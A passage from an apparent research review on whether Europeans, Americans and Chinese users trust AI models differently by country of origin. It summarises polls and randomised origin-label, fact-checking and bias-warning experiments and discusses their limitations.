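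Most of the suspicion Europeans have of Chinese firms therefore extends to American ones. This could be consumer ethnocentrism or a reasonable view of the law. TechCentral.ie's *Europeans distrust American and Chinese tech companies over their handling of data* (2026) points out that the EU's privacy rules apply to any company that processes Europeans' data, but that security laws in both the United States and China may compel companies to hand data to the authorities. A Belgian who worries about this has grounds to distrust both countries' firms, and more than one possible reason to distrust Chinese firms more.

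Animosity does not explain the order well. In the same survey, more people called the United States a threat to Europe (36%) than said so of China (29%). If hostility towards a country determined trust in its companies, American firms should have done worse. But Europeans were also more likely to call the United States an ally or partner (35%, against 18% for China), so their feelings about America are more divided. Animosity doesn't explain the national differences well either. In Poland, 37% saw China as a threat, compared with 23% in Germany, yet Poles were ten times as likely as Germans to trust Chinese firms with their data. Poles also trusted American firms much more than others did, perhaps because 58% of them regarded the United States as an ally or partner.

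Europeans do not seem to be put off by every kind of Chinese product. Cluster17 also asked about carmakers from outside Europe, particularly China, that sell cheaper electric cars there. Overall, 55% of respondents thought their arrival was positive for Europe, as did 57% of Germans. Since 98% of Germans distrusted Chinese firms with their data, at least 55% of Germans must have held both opinions. People can welcome the competition without trusting the cars, which also collect data, but the contrast fits the idea that Europeans object mainly to giving Chinese companies information.

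Few Americans trust large AI companies with their data either. In a June 2026 DuckDuckGo survey of US adults, 14% mostly or completely trusted these companies to protect their data, while 39% did not trust them at all (*56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, 2026). Only 25% knew that the government can subpoena AI chats. Some Americans may therefore worry about the Chinese state reading their conversations without realising that their own government can demand them, though a company can challenge a subpoena in court. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it benefits from such worries.

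### Whether the provider's home country decides a choice

Widespread distrust of foreign firms might lead Europeans to choose technology providers by nationality. In April 2026, YouGov asked 5,355 adults in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain what mattered most when they chose a technology provider, for example for email or cloud storage, and let them pick up to two reasons from a list. YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026) gives these figures.

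| | France | Germany | Italy | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the service | 43% | 40% | 47% | 42% | 46% |
| Price | 45% | 42% | 45% | 44% | 40% |
| Data security | 43% | 49% | 42% | 54% | 27% |
| Reputation | 14% | 10% | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| Headquarters in the EU or an allied country | 9% | 14% | 6% | 7% | 4% |

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a lobby group for large software companies in the United States, Europe and elsewhere, commissioned the survey. In *Europeans Value Openness, Security, and Quality in Choosing Tech Services* (2026), BSA cites the average of 8% for headquarters as evidence that Europeans do not judge providers by where they are based. BSA opposes rules that would shut foreign suppliers out of Europe, so this reading suits its members.

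The figures are sound, but they don't show that origin is unimportant. A Pole who avoids Chinese email services because she fears who might read her messages would probably tick "data security", the most popular answer in Poland, so her concern about China would not appear under headquarters. The headquarters option also groups the EU with "an allied country", so it may cover American companies and would not identify people who want a specifically European provider.

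People may also use nationality only to rule companies out, then choose among the rest for other reasons. Someone who never considered a Chinese email provider could choose between Google and a German one on price and quality. YouGov asked for the most important reasons to choose a provider, so its results would not show that earlier objection.

In a second question in the April survey, YouGov asked people to assume that all technology companies follow EU rules. On that assumption, 60% thought Europeans should be free to choose providers from anywhere, while 25% thought they should be able to choose only those with headquarters in the EU. Support for free choice ranged from 52% in France to 67% in Poland. The result suggests that most people would accept a foreign provider that obeyed the rules, but not necessarily one they suspected of breaking them. That suspicion is the main worry about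 Chinese providers. It accounts for much of the distrust of DeepSeek, and European data-protection authorities have acted against its app over the same concern.

YouGov got a seemingly opposite result in the same five countries a month earlier. Scott (2026), in *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*, reported that about 60% thought it a good idea to replace American services such as data storage and video calls with European ones, and 13% thought it a bad idea. If opinion did not change between March and April, at least a fifth of people both liked the idea of replacement and wanted free choice. The two views are compatible, since someone can hope for a good European alternative to Zoom and still object to a law requiring its use. The switch seemed unrealistic to 41% and realistic to 40%.

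Far more people say origin matters when asked how important it is than when asked to rank it. FRITZ!'s *European consumers mistrust Chinese routers* (2026) describes a YouGov poll in 14 European countries in which 55% said it was important or very important that a device was developed and made in Europe. FRITZ! is a European router maker, so it benefits from this result, just as BSA's members benefit from the 8%. Respondents can call origin important without giving anything up, whereas a limit of two choices makes them weigh it against price and quality. People also often don't know where their equipment comes from, so they can sincerely care about origin and never act on it. In every European country in the poll, most people assumed that the routers they could rent from major internet providers were European-made, even when they weren't.

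### Accepting a Chinese model but not a Chinese server

Artificial Analysis, whose model rankings many developers consult, asked more directly about Chinese models in its *AI Adoption Survey H1 2025* (2025). The survey covered 1,036 AI users, 252 of them in the United States and 292 in Europe. Of the 574 people who answered a question about using language models from Chinese developers, 55% said they would be willing to if the models were hosted outside China.

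The regional figures are more positive than any poll of the public. *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* (Jiang, 2025) reports that 71% of US and 87% of EU respondents were open to using Chinese models, but that more than half would use only models hosted on non-Chinese infrastructure. If that majority holds in each region, at most about 21% of US and 37% of EU respondents would accept a model running in China.

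These respondents are far from typical, because Artificial Analysis ran surveys on its own website and so mainly reached people interested enough in AI to compare models. Of the sample, 43% had engineering or technical jobs. If Americans answered the question in proportion to their share of the sample, about 140 of them did. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 8 points on the 71% figure, and a self-selected sample can be off by more. The survey also dates from the first half of 2025, when R1 was new and Kimi K3 did not exist. There seems to be no later edition.

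The hosting condition is still the most useful part of the result. Moving a model to another host changes who controls the service and the data but leaves the weights the same, so a person who accepts the model on one host but not another is objecting to who has that control, not only to the model's origin.

Animosity and consumer ethnocentrism should depend much less on the server's location, because an American who refuses Chinese goods on principle would still be using a Chinese product if Amazon ran it. These motives therefore can't be the main obstacle for the people who set the condition. Those people must also have a fair amount of functionality trust, since they wouldn't bother to rent a copy of a model they thought incompetent.

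Privacy is the most obvious reason for the condition, but there may be others. DeepSeek's own servers were overloaded after R1's launch, so some developers may have preferred a Western host because it would stay online. Others may have been following their employer's rules about where data can go. Artificial Analysis also asked about this condition only for Chinese models, so its survey doesn't show whether European respondents want American models to run in Europe too. They probably do, since Public First found that more than three-quarters of people want their data kept in their own country.

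Around 29% of the Americans and 13% of the Europeans were not open to Chinese models even with the hosting condition. Moving the server does not address objections to the slant that training leaves in the weights, fears of hidden behaviour, or reluctance to help a Chinese company succeed. Techno-nationalism would predict the larger American share, since the United States has a lead to defend, but stricter rules at work could also explain it. Artificial Analysis did not publish reasons that would separate these explanations.

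In Europe, 93% of the public distrust Chinese companies with their data, while 87% of AI users are open to Chinese models. These figures come from very different groups, but even the same person could give both answers, because a model hosted by someone other than its developer sends the developer no data.

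## Experiments that change only the stated nationality of an AI

In an origin-label experiment, researchers give everyone the same AI but tell a randomly chosen half that it comes from one country and the other half that it comes from another. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) ran one with 403 Americans in *The persuasive power of large language models*. Participants who thought their chatbot was Chinese had slightly less human-like trust in it than those who thought it was American, but they considered it just as competent, and it changed their minds about as much in a debate.

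### Why the label has to be random

Polls that compare DeepSeek with ChatGPT mix the effect of nationality with the effects of brand and familiarity. Telling people where a brand comes from and then asking them again isolates the effect of nationality better, but still not well enough. In a British survey about Huawei, YouGov asked people whether they trusted the computer maker Lenovo and the phone maker Oppo, told them both brands were Chinese, and asked again at the end. Trust in Lenovo fell from 32% to 20%, and trust in Oppo from 13% to 9%.

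Some of that fall is probably a country-of-origin effect. But the survey also asked about China itself, which 63% of respondents considered untrustworthy, so they had spent several minutes thinking about its faults by the end. They may also have guessed what the pollster was looking for when the same question came up twice.

Random assignment avoids both problems. Each participant sees one label and answers once, so nothing draws attention to the comparison. The AI is the same for everyone, and the two groups differ only by chance in age, politics and experience with AI. If one group then trusts the AI less by more than chance would explain, the label must be the cause.

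These experiments change only the AI's stated nationality, so they measure only how people react to the label "Chinese" and can't show whether distrust of real Chinese models is justified.

### A debate with DiscoveryAI or ZhengheAI

Liu and colleagues recruited participants in April 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched them to the American population by age, sex and ethnicity. Graduates made up 53% of the sample, compared with 37% of the country.

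Each participant got one of two statements at random, either the political "Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security" or the non-political "Social Media Makes People Stupid". Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, which left no neutral answer, and filled in a questionnaire about national pride.

They then read about a newly released model. Half read about DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and half about ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. (Zheng He was a fifteenth-century Chinese admiral.) The two descriptions were identical apart from the names and nationalities. Both praised the model as "state-of-the-art" and credited it to American or Chinese innovation. Participants then answered eleven questions about trust. Some were about the model's competence, and these gave a score for functionality trust. Others, such as whether it cared about people's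 well-being, gave a score for human-like trust.

In the debate, each participant wrote three messages of at least ten words, and the chatbot replied to each. Both "models" were OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave it the participant's original rating and told it to argue the opposite side. Afterwards, participants rated the statement again and said how objective the chatbot had been. The researchers then asked them to recall the model's name and country, excluded the 40 of 443 who could not, and explained the purpose of the experiment.

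### What the Chinese label changed

The chatbot raised participants' average agreement with the side it argued for from 25 to 36, where 100 means full agreement. The typical participant still disagreed with the chatbot, but less strongly.

Labeling the model Chinese rather than American lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect. This measure, Cohen's d, divides the gap between the two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual answers. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the "American" model would have the higher trust about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the label had no effect, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.46 standard deviations.

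The two groups did not differ significantly on the other measures. This alone is weak evidence that the groups were alike, because a study with too few participants can miss a real difference. Liu and colleagues therefore used two further methods to check for positive evidence of no difference.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a gap that the researchers consider large enough to matter. Liu and colleagues set that gap at 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. A Bayes factor compares how well two explanations fit the data, so a factor of 12 in favour of "no difference" means that the results were 12 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had some effect.

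| Outcome | Did the test rule out a gap of 0.28 or more? | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality trust, before the debate | Yes | 20.1 |
| Change in agreement, from the ratings | Yes | 12.0 |
| Change in agreement, from the messages | Yes | 20.1 |
| Points conceded to the chatbot | Yes | 18.4 |
| Perceived objectivity, after the debate | No, but narrowly | 9.0 |
| Anger in the messages | No | 3.1 |
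| Counter-arguments against the chatbot | No | 1.5 |

The evidence for equal functionality trust is as strong as it could be, because with 403 people the Bayes factor formula can't give much more than 20 in favour of no difference. For human-like trust, the same formula gives a factor of only about 1.5 in favour of a real difference. The formula tends to understate the evidence for small effects, because it compares "no difference" with a difference that could be very large. Even so, the study's only finding that the label made a difference has weaker evidence than most of its findings of no difference.

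Participants' messages could have revealed resistance that the ratings missed, so Liu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.5, score all 1,209 messages without access to the label each writer had seen. People conceded about three times as many points in the later rounds as in the first, whichever model they thought they were debating. Only 10 messages insulted the AI or its origin, four in the American group and six in the Chinese one. Participants made slightly fewer counter-arguments against the "Chinese" model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

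### National pride made people harder to persuade by either model

The national pride questionnaire measured collective narcissism, the belief that one's own group is exceptional and does not get the recognition it deserves. It includes the statement "My national group deserves special treatment." People who score highly are quick to see criticism of their country as an attack. Collective narcissism differs from patriotism, since people can love their country without feeling that others slight it.

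Liu and colleagues expected people who scored high on national pride to resist persuasion by the "Chinese" model in particular, but they resisted the "American" model just as much. High scorers also showed no larger gap in human-like trust between the two labels. If nationalism explained the distrust of Chinese AI, that gap should have grown with national pride.

The general resistance is a weak effect that the researchers had not predicted. Collective narcissism explained about 1% of the variation in how much people changed their opinions. The researchers suggest that people who are narcissistic about their nation may also be narcissistic about themselves, and so dislike changing their opinions no matter who argues with them. The scale also measures only one kind of nationalism. A person can be hostile to the Chinese government, or want America to win the AI race, without feeling that Americans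 are under-appreciated.

### How far the findings reach

Participants had not heard of DiscoveryAI or ZhengheAI, so the experiment shows the effect of nationality without a brand's reputation. Nationality had no effect on perceived competence, even though the country-of-origin effect should be strongest for unfamiliar brands. Perhaps Americans no longer assume that Chinese technology is inferior, which would fit polls in which many of them put China ahead in AI. But participants had also just read that the model was "state-of-the-art" and may have believed it.

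The invented names also differ in more than nationality. "Discovery" is a familiar English word with pleasant associations, while many Americans would hesitate over how to pronounce "Zhenghe". Some of the small gap in human-like trust could come from the names. Using the same name under both labels would test this.

Liu and colleagues measured trust only before the debate, so the gap in trust reflects first impressions. It may have closed once people found the "Chinese" model polite and reasonable, or it may have lasted without affecting the debate. Ratings of objectivity after the debate did not differ significantly between the labels, which hints that the gap closed. But objectivity is only part of human-like trust, and the equivalence test narrowly failed to show that the ratings were equivalent.

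Another difficulty is that people who forgot the label were excluded after random assignment. The number of messages shows that 181 people remained in the American group and 222 in the Chinese group. If the groups started out equal, nearly all of the 40 people excluded had seen the American label. Random assignment can also produce uneven groups, but an imbalance this large would occur only about one time in 20. If most of the excluded people did come from the American group, those who remained in it were probably more attentive on average than the Chinese group, which could explain part of the gap in trust. Comparing all 443 people would show whether the exclusions affected the result.

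Everyone left in the sample after the exclusions remembered the label, which should make a Chinese label look more powerful. This strengthens the finding that the label did not reduce persuasion. In ordinary use, many people don't know or care where a model comes from, particularly when it runs inside another company's app, so their reaction to its nationality is probably even weaker.

The result for the political topic is much less certain. About 200 people debated surveillance, roughly half with each label, and the Bayes factor for no difference was only 3.5, compared with 14 for the debate about social media. By the researchers' formula, 3.5 corresponds to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly as large as the gap in human-like trust. The gap was not significant, and the Bayes factor does not show which label it favoured. The equivalence test was inconclusive, so a moderate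 effect of nationality in a political argument remains possible.

Two opposite reactions could also cancel out in the average. The chatbot always argued against the participant's own view, so supporters of surveillance debated a "Chinese" AI that criticised government surveillance, while opponents debated one that defended it. An American might well distrust a Chinese AI that defends surveillance and be impressed by one that criticises it. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment was too small to test this.

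The two kinds of trust seemed to work differently among people who debated surveillance with the "Chinese" model. Those with more functionality trust moved further towards its position, but those with more human-like trust moved less. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who see a foreign AI as sincere may also see it as sincerely committed to its makers' values. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because they found the pattern after their planned analysis had failed. The pattern also comes from a group of about 100 people.

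### Fact-checks from an American or a Chinese AI

A second experiment found a clearer effect of nationality. Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, studied 139 people in Singapore who often got their news from social media. Participants read four posts about health, two true and two false, on subjects such as the side effects of chemotherapy and the risks of Bluetooth earbuds, and rated how credible each one was. Then they saw one of the false posts again with a red warning triangle and a message that either a "U.S.-based AI model" or a "China-based AI model" had marked it as fake. Random assignment gave 63 people the American version and 76 the Chinese one.

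Both warnings greatly reduced belief in the false post, whose average credibility fell from 4.32 to 1.54 on a five-point scale. The two groups differed by about 0.32 points, with a plausible range from 0.11 to 0.53. Chua and Han do not report each group's average, but their discussion implies that the American warning worked better. The difference is about half a standard deviation, twice the trust gap in the debate experiment, but small beside the overall fall of 2.8 points.

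Participants' ratings of the fact-checker's credibility accounted for about half of the difference (0.163 points). The remaining 0.156 points were not statistically significant, so Chua and Han conclude that credibility accounted for all of the difference. But 139 people are too few to show that the remainder is zero. The part that worked through credibility depended on how much the news topic mattered to the reader, not on how much the reader knew about AI.

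Consumer ethnocentrism can't explain the result, since both AIs were foreign to people in Singapore. A brand name can't explain it either, because the labels gave only a country. But the sample is small and unrepresentative. Participants helped to recruit one another, and 45% were in their twenties. Neither this experiment nor the one with DiscoveryAI included a group shown no nationality or a third nationality, so we can't tell whether the American label raised trust or the Chinese label lowered it.

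The two experiments may have had different results because the fact-checker gave no reasons. Readers who saw only "marked fake" had little besides the fact-checker's nationality to help them decide whether to believe it, while participants in the debate could judge the arguments themselves. If so, users might accept a Chinese model's code, which they can test, but not its verdict on a news story. The task may matter too, because deciding which news is false is close to what Chinese censors do, and a Chinese AI may therefore seem an especially poor choice for it.

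### Warnings about bias are stronger than a nationality

People can discount what a chatbot tells them if they know enough about its bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a three-round conversation with a chatbot they knew was ChatGPT. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

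Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random. One was blank, and another explained that AI in general can be biased despite its makers' efforts. A third warned Republicans that ChatGPT's training data leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right. The fourth added true facts about the political donations or remarks of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

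| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken view (scale of 0 to 4) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 | |
| General notice about bias | No significant difference from blank | None detected |
| Warning of bias towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning, with Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

Among participants who saw the blank screen, 34% gave up their mistaken view completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. The chatbot still changed many people's minds in every group. Participants who read the strongest warning wrote longer messages and argued back more. The warnings' effects did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats, or between strong and weak supporters of a party. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that the strongest warning slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots in general.

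A nationality label alone gives readers much less information than these warnings did. A Republican who reads that ChatGPT leans left knows which side its errors are likely to favour, while an American who reads that ZhengheAI is Chinese has to guess at its bias, and there is no obvious Chinese position on whether social media makes people stupid. The general notice about bias also left out which way the AI leaned, and it too had no detectable effect.

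But the two studies may disagree less than they seem to. The strongest warning had an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, which is smaller than the 0.28 that Liu and colleagues set out to exclude. The scales are not identical, but an experiment the size of theirs would have detected a similar effect only about half the time. On their 100-point scale, 0.28 standard deviations is about 5 points, and the average participant moved 10. Their test therefore rules out that the Chinese label halved the chatbot's persuasiveness, but not that it reduced it by a quarter. Settling the question would take around 2,000 people, as in the study with warnings.

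Liu and colleagues suggest their label also had little effect because the Chinese government had nothing to gain from either argument. It did have something to gain in the British experiment that Davies, Edney and Williams describe in *Public Opinion and China's Strategic Communication*. They showed Chinese state media messages about whether a Chinese company should help build nuclear power stations in Britain to a representative sample of the public. Some messages contained threats and others gently pointed out the consequences of excluding the company. Both kinds turned people against the Chinese position, especially those who already saw China as a security threat.

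People may react differently to a nuclear power station than to a chatbot, and more strongly to an official newspaper than to a company's AI. But people in the debate experiment had no reason to suspect an ulterior motive behind the chatbot. An experiment that asked a "Chinese" model to defend China's policy on Taiwan would come closer to the situation people worry about. Another useful version would add a sentence about who controls the model, such as "Chinese law requires this model to support the government's positions", to see whether people become as wary as they were of a politically biased ChatGPT.

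### What makes people support a ban or a purchase

Participants in the debate experiment could not turn down the "Chinese" chatbot. Outside a laboratory, distrust may have most of its effect before people talk to a chatbot, when they choose which model to use or whether to allow one at all. Experimenters have studied such choices mainly with other technologies.

*U.S. Public Opinion and Government Regulation of Foreign Social Media Apps* (2025) describes a conjoint experiment from November 2024, in which 1,494 participants judged imaginary products made up of several features. The features varied at random and independently of one another, so the researchers could calculate how much each one changed the answers. Real apps often combine such features. A Chinese app, for example, may be foreign, close to the state and vague about privacy.

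Security mattered most. People were less likely to want a ban if an app posed little risk to American military, intelligence or business interests, protected users' data well or was privately owned. It also mattered whether the app's home country let in American apps and whether the app created jobs in the United States. Particular features of the app mattered less. *U.S. Public Opinion and Government Regulation of Foreign Social Media Apps* also reports very little difference between groups of respondents. By contrast, when people are asked how important American leadership in AI is, Republicans and older people care much more than others.

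These results suggest that people who want to ban a Chinese app often object to things that could be changed, such as its owner or its handling of data. AI users who accept a Chinese model only if it runs outside China seem to reason the same way. But participants in the experiment were told how risky each app was, whereas in ordinary life people have to judge the risk themselves and may rely on nationality to do so. A Chinese company that protected its users' data would still have to convince people that it did.

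Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, tested whether a low price can overcome such doubts, which matters for AI because low cost is one of the main attractions of Chinese models. In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, he asked 1,793 Britons to imagine that their government was buying surveillance cameras for public places. They could choose a British firm or a foreign one whose cameras were equally good. He randomly varied whether the foreign firm was American or Chinese, and whether it charged the same price as the British firm or half as much.

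Among people who chose a firm, 91% preferred the British one when its rival was Chinese, and 83% when its rival was American. A half-price offer from the rival reduced support for the British firm by 21 percentage points if the rival was American, but by only 7 if it was Chinese. The 7-point fall was not significant at the 5% level with all of Singer's statistical controls.

Participants do not seem to have chosen on quality. They had read that the cameras were equally good, and only 12 mentioned a difference in quality when Singer asked them to explain their choice. Some said the question reminded them of Huawei. When participants ranked five countries as suppliers, Britain came first, followed by Germany and the United States at about the same level, then China, then Russia. Singer interprets this to mean that people prefer allies and are willing to save money only when the supplier does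 not threaten their security.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared only one ally with one rival. The United States is also an English-speaking democracy, and either trait could make its products more acceptable than China's. More than a quarter of participants in each group did not want the government to buy any cameras, and Singer's main comparison excludes both them and the undecided. The preference for British cameras over American ones also shows that home loyalty, or the wish for national control, plays a large part in these choices. Government surveillance is an extreme case too, and someone who would reject Chinese cameras there may happily use a Chinese chatbot to plan a holiday.

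Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, come closer to AI, but their evidence is only a pilot study of 199 Americans. They asked whether the government should encourage or restrict a popular technology, either AI or electric cars. They varied how advanced the technology was and whether its owner was domestic, from a friendly foreign country or from a competitor country, without naming any country. The table gives the average support for encouraging its use.

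| | Domestic | Friendly country | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average technology | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Most advanced technology | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Support was 0.3 lower for a competitor's technology than for a friend's, but the gap was not significant at the 5% level. The drop in support from domestic to friendly foreign technology was at least as large, and twice as large when the technology was advanced. If a larger study confirms this pattern, better performance would not help foreign AI win public approval in the United States and might even reduce it, as techno-nationalism would predict. But with about 200 people spread over so many versions, the differences between the two rows could easily be due to chance.

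## How Chinese users judge Chinese and American AI

Americans in Zhang and Zu's pilot study supported domestic technology more than technology from a friendly foreign country, so some of the West's reserve towards Chinese AI may be a preference for domestic technology. Chinese users help test this, because for them DeepSeek is the domestic product and ChatGPT comes from the rival power. The Chinese users studied so far tend to favour Chinese AI, more because they feel close to it than because they think it works better. But this preference nearly disappears among people with only lukewarm trust in their government, and some people turn to ChatGPT because the Chinese government does not control it.

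### A survey of people who use both countries' AI

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 adults in mainland China between February and April 2025 for *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*. All of them had used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI tool in the previous three months. The published averages imply that about 65% were students, whose average age was 19.

Participants rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT from 1 to 5 on two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is belief in the system's competence and reliability, so it matches functionality trust. Affective trust overlaps with human-like trust, but its questions are more about closeness than honesty, for example whether people would share their feelings with the system and expect it to understand them. Participants also rated how much they trusted the government and the Communist Party, including on AI policy.

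| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, everyone | 3.58 | 3.50 | +0.08 |
| with lower trust in government | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| with higher trust in government | 3.81 | 3.62 | +0.19 |
| Affective trust, everyone | 3.44 | 3.18 | +0.26 |
| with lower trust in government | 3.20 | 3.11 | +0.09 |
| with higher trust in government | 3.68 | 3.25 | +0.43 |

The gap in affective trust is 0.38 standard deviations, about three times the gap in cognitive trust. Similarly, American participants in Liu and colleagues' origin-label experiment placed less human-like trust in a chatbot labelled "Chinese" but thought it just as competent. People in both countries seem to accept that the rival country's AI works but feel less warmly towards it. The sizes of the effects in the two studies are not comparable, because the Chinese participants rated two real brands with different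 reputations.

"Lower" and "higher" in the table mean one standard deviation below and above the average, or about 2.9 and 4.4 on the five-point scale. People with "lower" trust were therefore close to neutral about the government. The survey provides little evidence about Chinese users who actively distrust the government, and they may well prefer ChatGPT.

### Why the survey cannot settle the cause

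Huang and colleagues argue that trust in government shapes trust in AI, because people who believe that the state regulates well assume that a Chinese model is safe and see it as part of the nation. This is plausible, but they measured everything at the same time, so trust in AI could also shape trust in government. Their questions about government included whether it could meet the challenges of AI, and someone impressed by DeepSeek might well have answered yes for that reason.

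National pride could have raised people's opinion of the government and of DeepSeek at the same time. The survey began weeks after R1's launch, when a "national destiny" story about DeepSeek was spreading in Chinese media. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek and Destiny*, the story started with Feng Ji, the creator of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, who called DeepSeek an achievement on the level of national destiny. Zhou Hongyi, who chairs the security company Qihoo 360, then placed DeepSeek in an "AI Avengers Team" against American dominance.

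A third explanation is that some people give high ratings to everything. Between the lower and higher levels of trust in government, cognitive trust rises by 0.45 points for DeepSeek and by 0.24 points for ChatGPT. Trusting the Chinese government is not an obvious reason to think an American chatbot is reliable, so about half of the link between trust in government and DeepSeek's perceived competence may reflect a generally trusting outlook or a habit of agreeing with questionnaires. For affective trust, the share is about 30%.

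The order of the questions may have added to the gap. In the printed questionnaire, participants answer eight questions about the government and the Party, then rate their trust in DeepSeek, then in ChatGPT. *National Identity Salience Increases Trust in National Products* (Chao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found that people trust their country's products more when their national identity is on their minds. Rating the Party first may have led participants to think of DeepSeek as a national product more than they usually do.

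Huang and colleagues also suggest that people who trust the government see a Chinese model's refusals as protection, and so do not hold the censorship against it. This remains a guess, because none of the questions about DeepSeek mentions refusals or filtering. Researchers could test it by showing people a refusal and asking what they made of it. To find out whether trust in government comes first, they would need to question the same people repeatedly, ideally before and after a major Chinese release.

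### What 20 users in Shanghai said

Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai between January and March 2025 for *Which AI do you trust?*, published in Melbourne Asia Review. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese tools, such as DeepSeek, Ernie Bot and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. Qu and Wang recruited participants through community contacts and an open call online, so this proportion can't be generalized to Shanghai or China.

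The interviewees seldom gave technical reasons. A high-school teacher in her forties prepared lessons with Doubao because it felt like "supporting our own team", an example of consumer ethnocentrism. An office worker in her thirties liked Doubao partly because it seemed to understand Chinese society. She also thought she could defend her rights as a citizen if a Chinese company mishandled her data, but if the data leaked to the United States, "I wouldn't even know which number to call". A Dutch person could have the same worry about DeepSeek, and neither of them would have to dislike the other country to feel this way.

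A graduate student in her twenties normally used DeepSeek because she suspected that ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government. When she wanted to complain about her university, she used ChatGPT, since "at least then the Chinese government won't know what I said". She did not assume that either service was private, and chose the one whose government was less likely to act on what she wrote.

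By her reasoning, an ordinary person in Ohio with something to hide from his own government would be safer telling DeepSeek than an American chatbot. The American authorities can obtain his chats and prosecute him, while the Chinese authorities can do little to him. Few Americans seem to think this way, perhaps because only a quarter of them know that their government can subpoena AI chats. The same reasoning suggests that a Chinese dissident in Toronto, or anyone with family in China, would be safer using an American model.

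Some interviewees also criticised Chinese models for the same reasons Western journalists do. A lawyer in his forties said that Chinese AI gave "template-like" answers about the government's shortcomings and never named a real flaw, whereas ChatGPT offered several specific criticisms, so he trusted ChatGPT more. A university student felt culturally closer to Chinese AI but thought it sometimes hid things. Neither man was obviously hostile to China, so complaints about censorship cannot come only from Western animosity. Qu and Wang caution that a more candid answer is not necessarily a truer one, and that American models also have filters, though looser ones on political subjects.

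### Domestic AI for domestic questions

The teacher's loyalty to Chinese models would apply to any task, but other research suggests that the preference depends on the subject. In the four studies in *The Domestic AI Advantage* (Shen, Hu and Liang, 2026), consumers were more likely to adopt content about their own country when it came from a domestic AI. For content about a foreign country, they had no preference between domestic and foreign AI.

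Shen, Hu and Liang attribute domestic AI's advantage on domestic subjects to a common belief that it handles them better. Loyalty would not explain this pattern, since a loyal shopper should prefer the domestic product for every subject. The advantage weakened when there was an effort to adapt the foreign AI to the local market. The result may not be specific to China, because the paper's abstract calls the participants only "consumers" and doesn't give their nationality. It also doesn't give the size of the effects.

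If the finding holds in the West, an American would hesitate to ask Kimi about American tax law but not about French cooking. Chinese developers could also win over some Western users by adapting their models, perhaps with local servers or better answers about local law. Trust on questions about China is harder to predict, because a Western user might expect DeepSeek's answers to be better informed but also to leave more out.

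### Rivalry on both sides

Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China about whom people trusted to govern AI. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. A preference for one's own country does not explain why they trusted the rival less than the European Union. Chinese respondents' distrust of Washington resembles American distrust of Beijing, though the two are not necessarily equally justified. People who thought AI was good for society and who supported international cooperation trusted most of these bodies more, including the rival government.

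The pattern may partly reflect a general human tendency to favour one's own group. In *Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents* (Sun, Xu and Xu, 2024), 160 people in China and 160 in the United States played a trust game, in which a player typically risks money in the hope that a partner will return some of it. Both samples trusted an AI from their own group more than one from another group. The abstract does not define the groups as nations, so the study supports the general tendency but does not show how strong national feeling is.

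Edmund Cheng, a professor at City University of Hong Kong, presented a direct study of national feeling at the University of Hong Kong in July 2026. The public record of his talk, *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, is an abstract with no sample sizes or figures. The abstract does not name the country, but it mentions a domestic hardware company under sanctions, which fits China and Huawei. An earlier talk by Cheng, Dong, Walker and colleagues (2025), *ChatGPT, A New Battlefield of Techno-Nationalism in China*, was explicitly about China.

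Cheng analysed social media discussions and found that people repeated stories of unfair treatment, which began with the sanctions, when judging a foreign AI, but discussed a domestic AI in terms of breakthroughs and pride. He then ran a survey experiment in which messages presenting technology as a national threat significantly lowered positive feelings towards the foreign AI. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on Western readers of stories about an AI race with China.

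In the last part, an origin-label experiment, participants judged an identical model that Cheng attributed to their own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. The third label gives a neutral point of comparison that the experiments in the United States and Singapore lacked. The abstract reports only the general conclusion that people judge AI by its geopolitical identity as well as its abilities, so it is still unclear whether a home label raises trust or a rival's label lowers it.

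### What carries over to Western users

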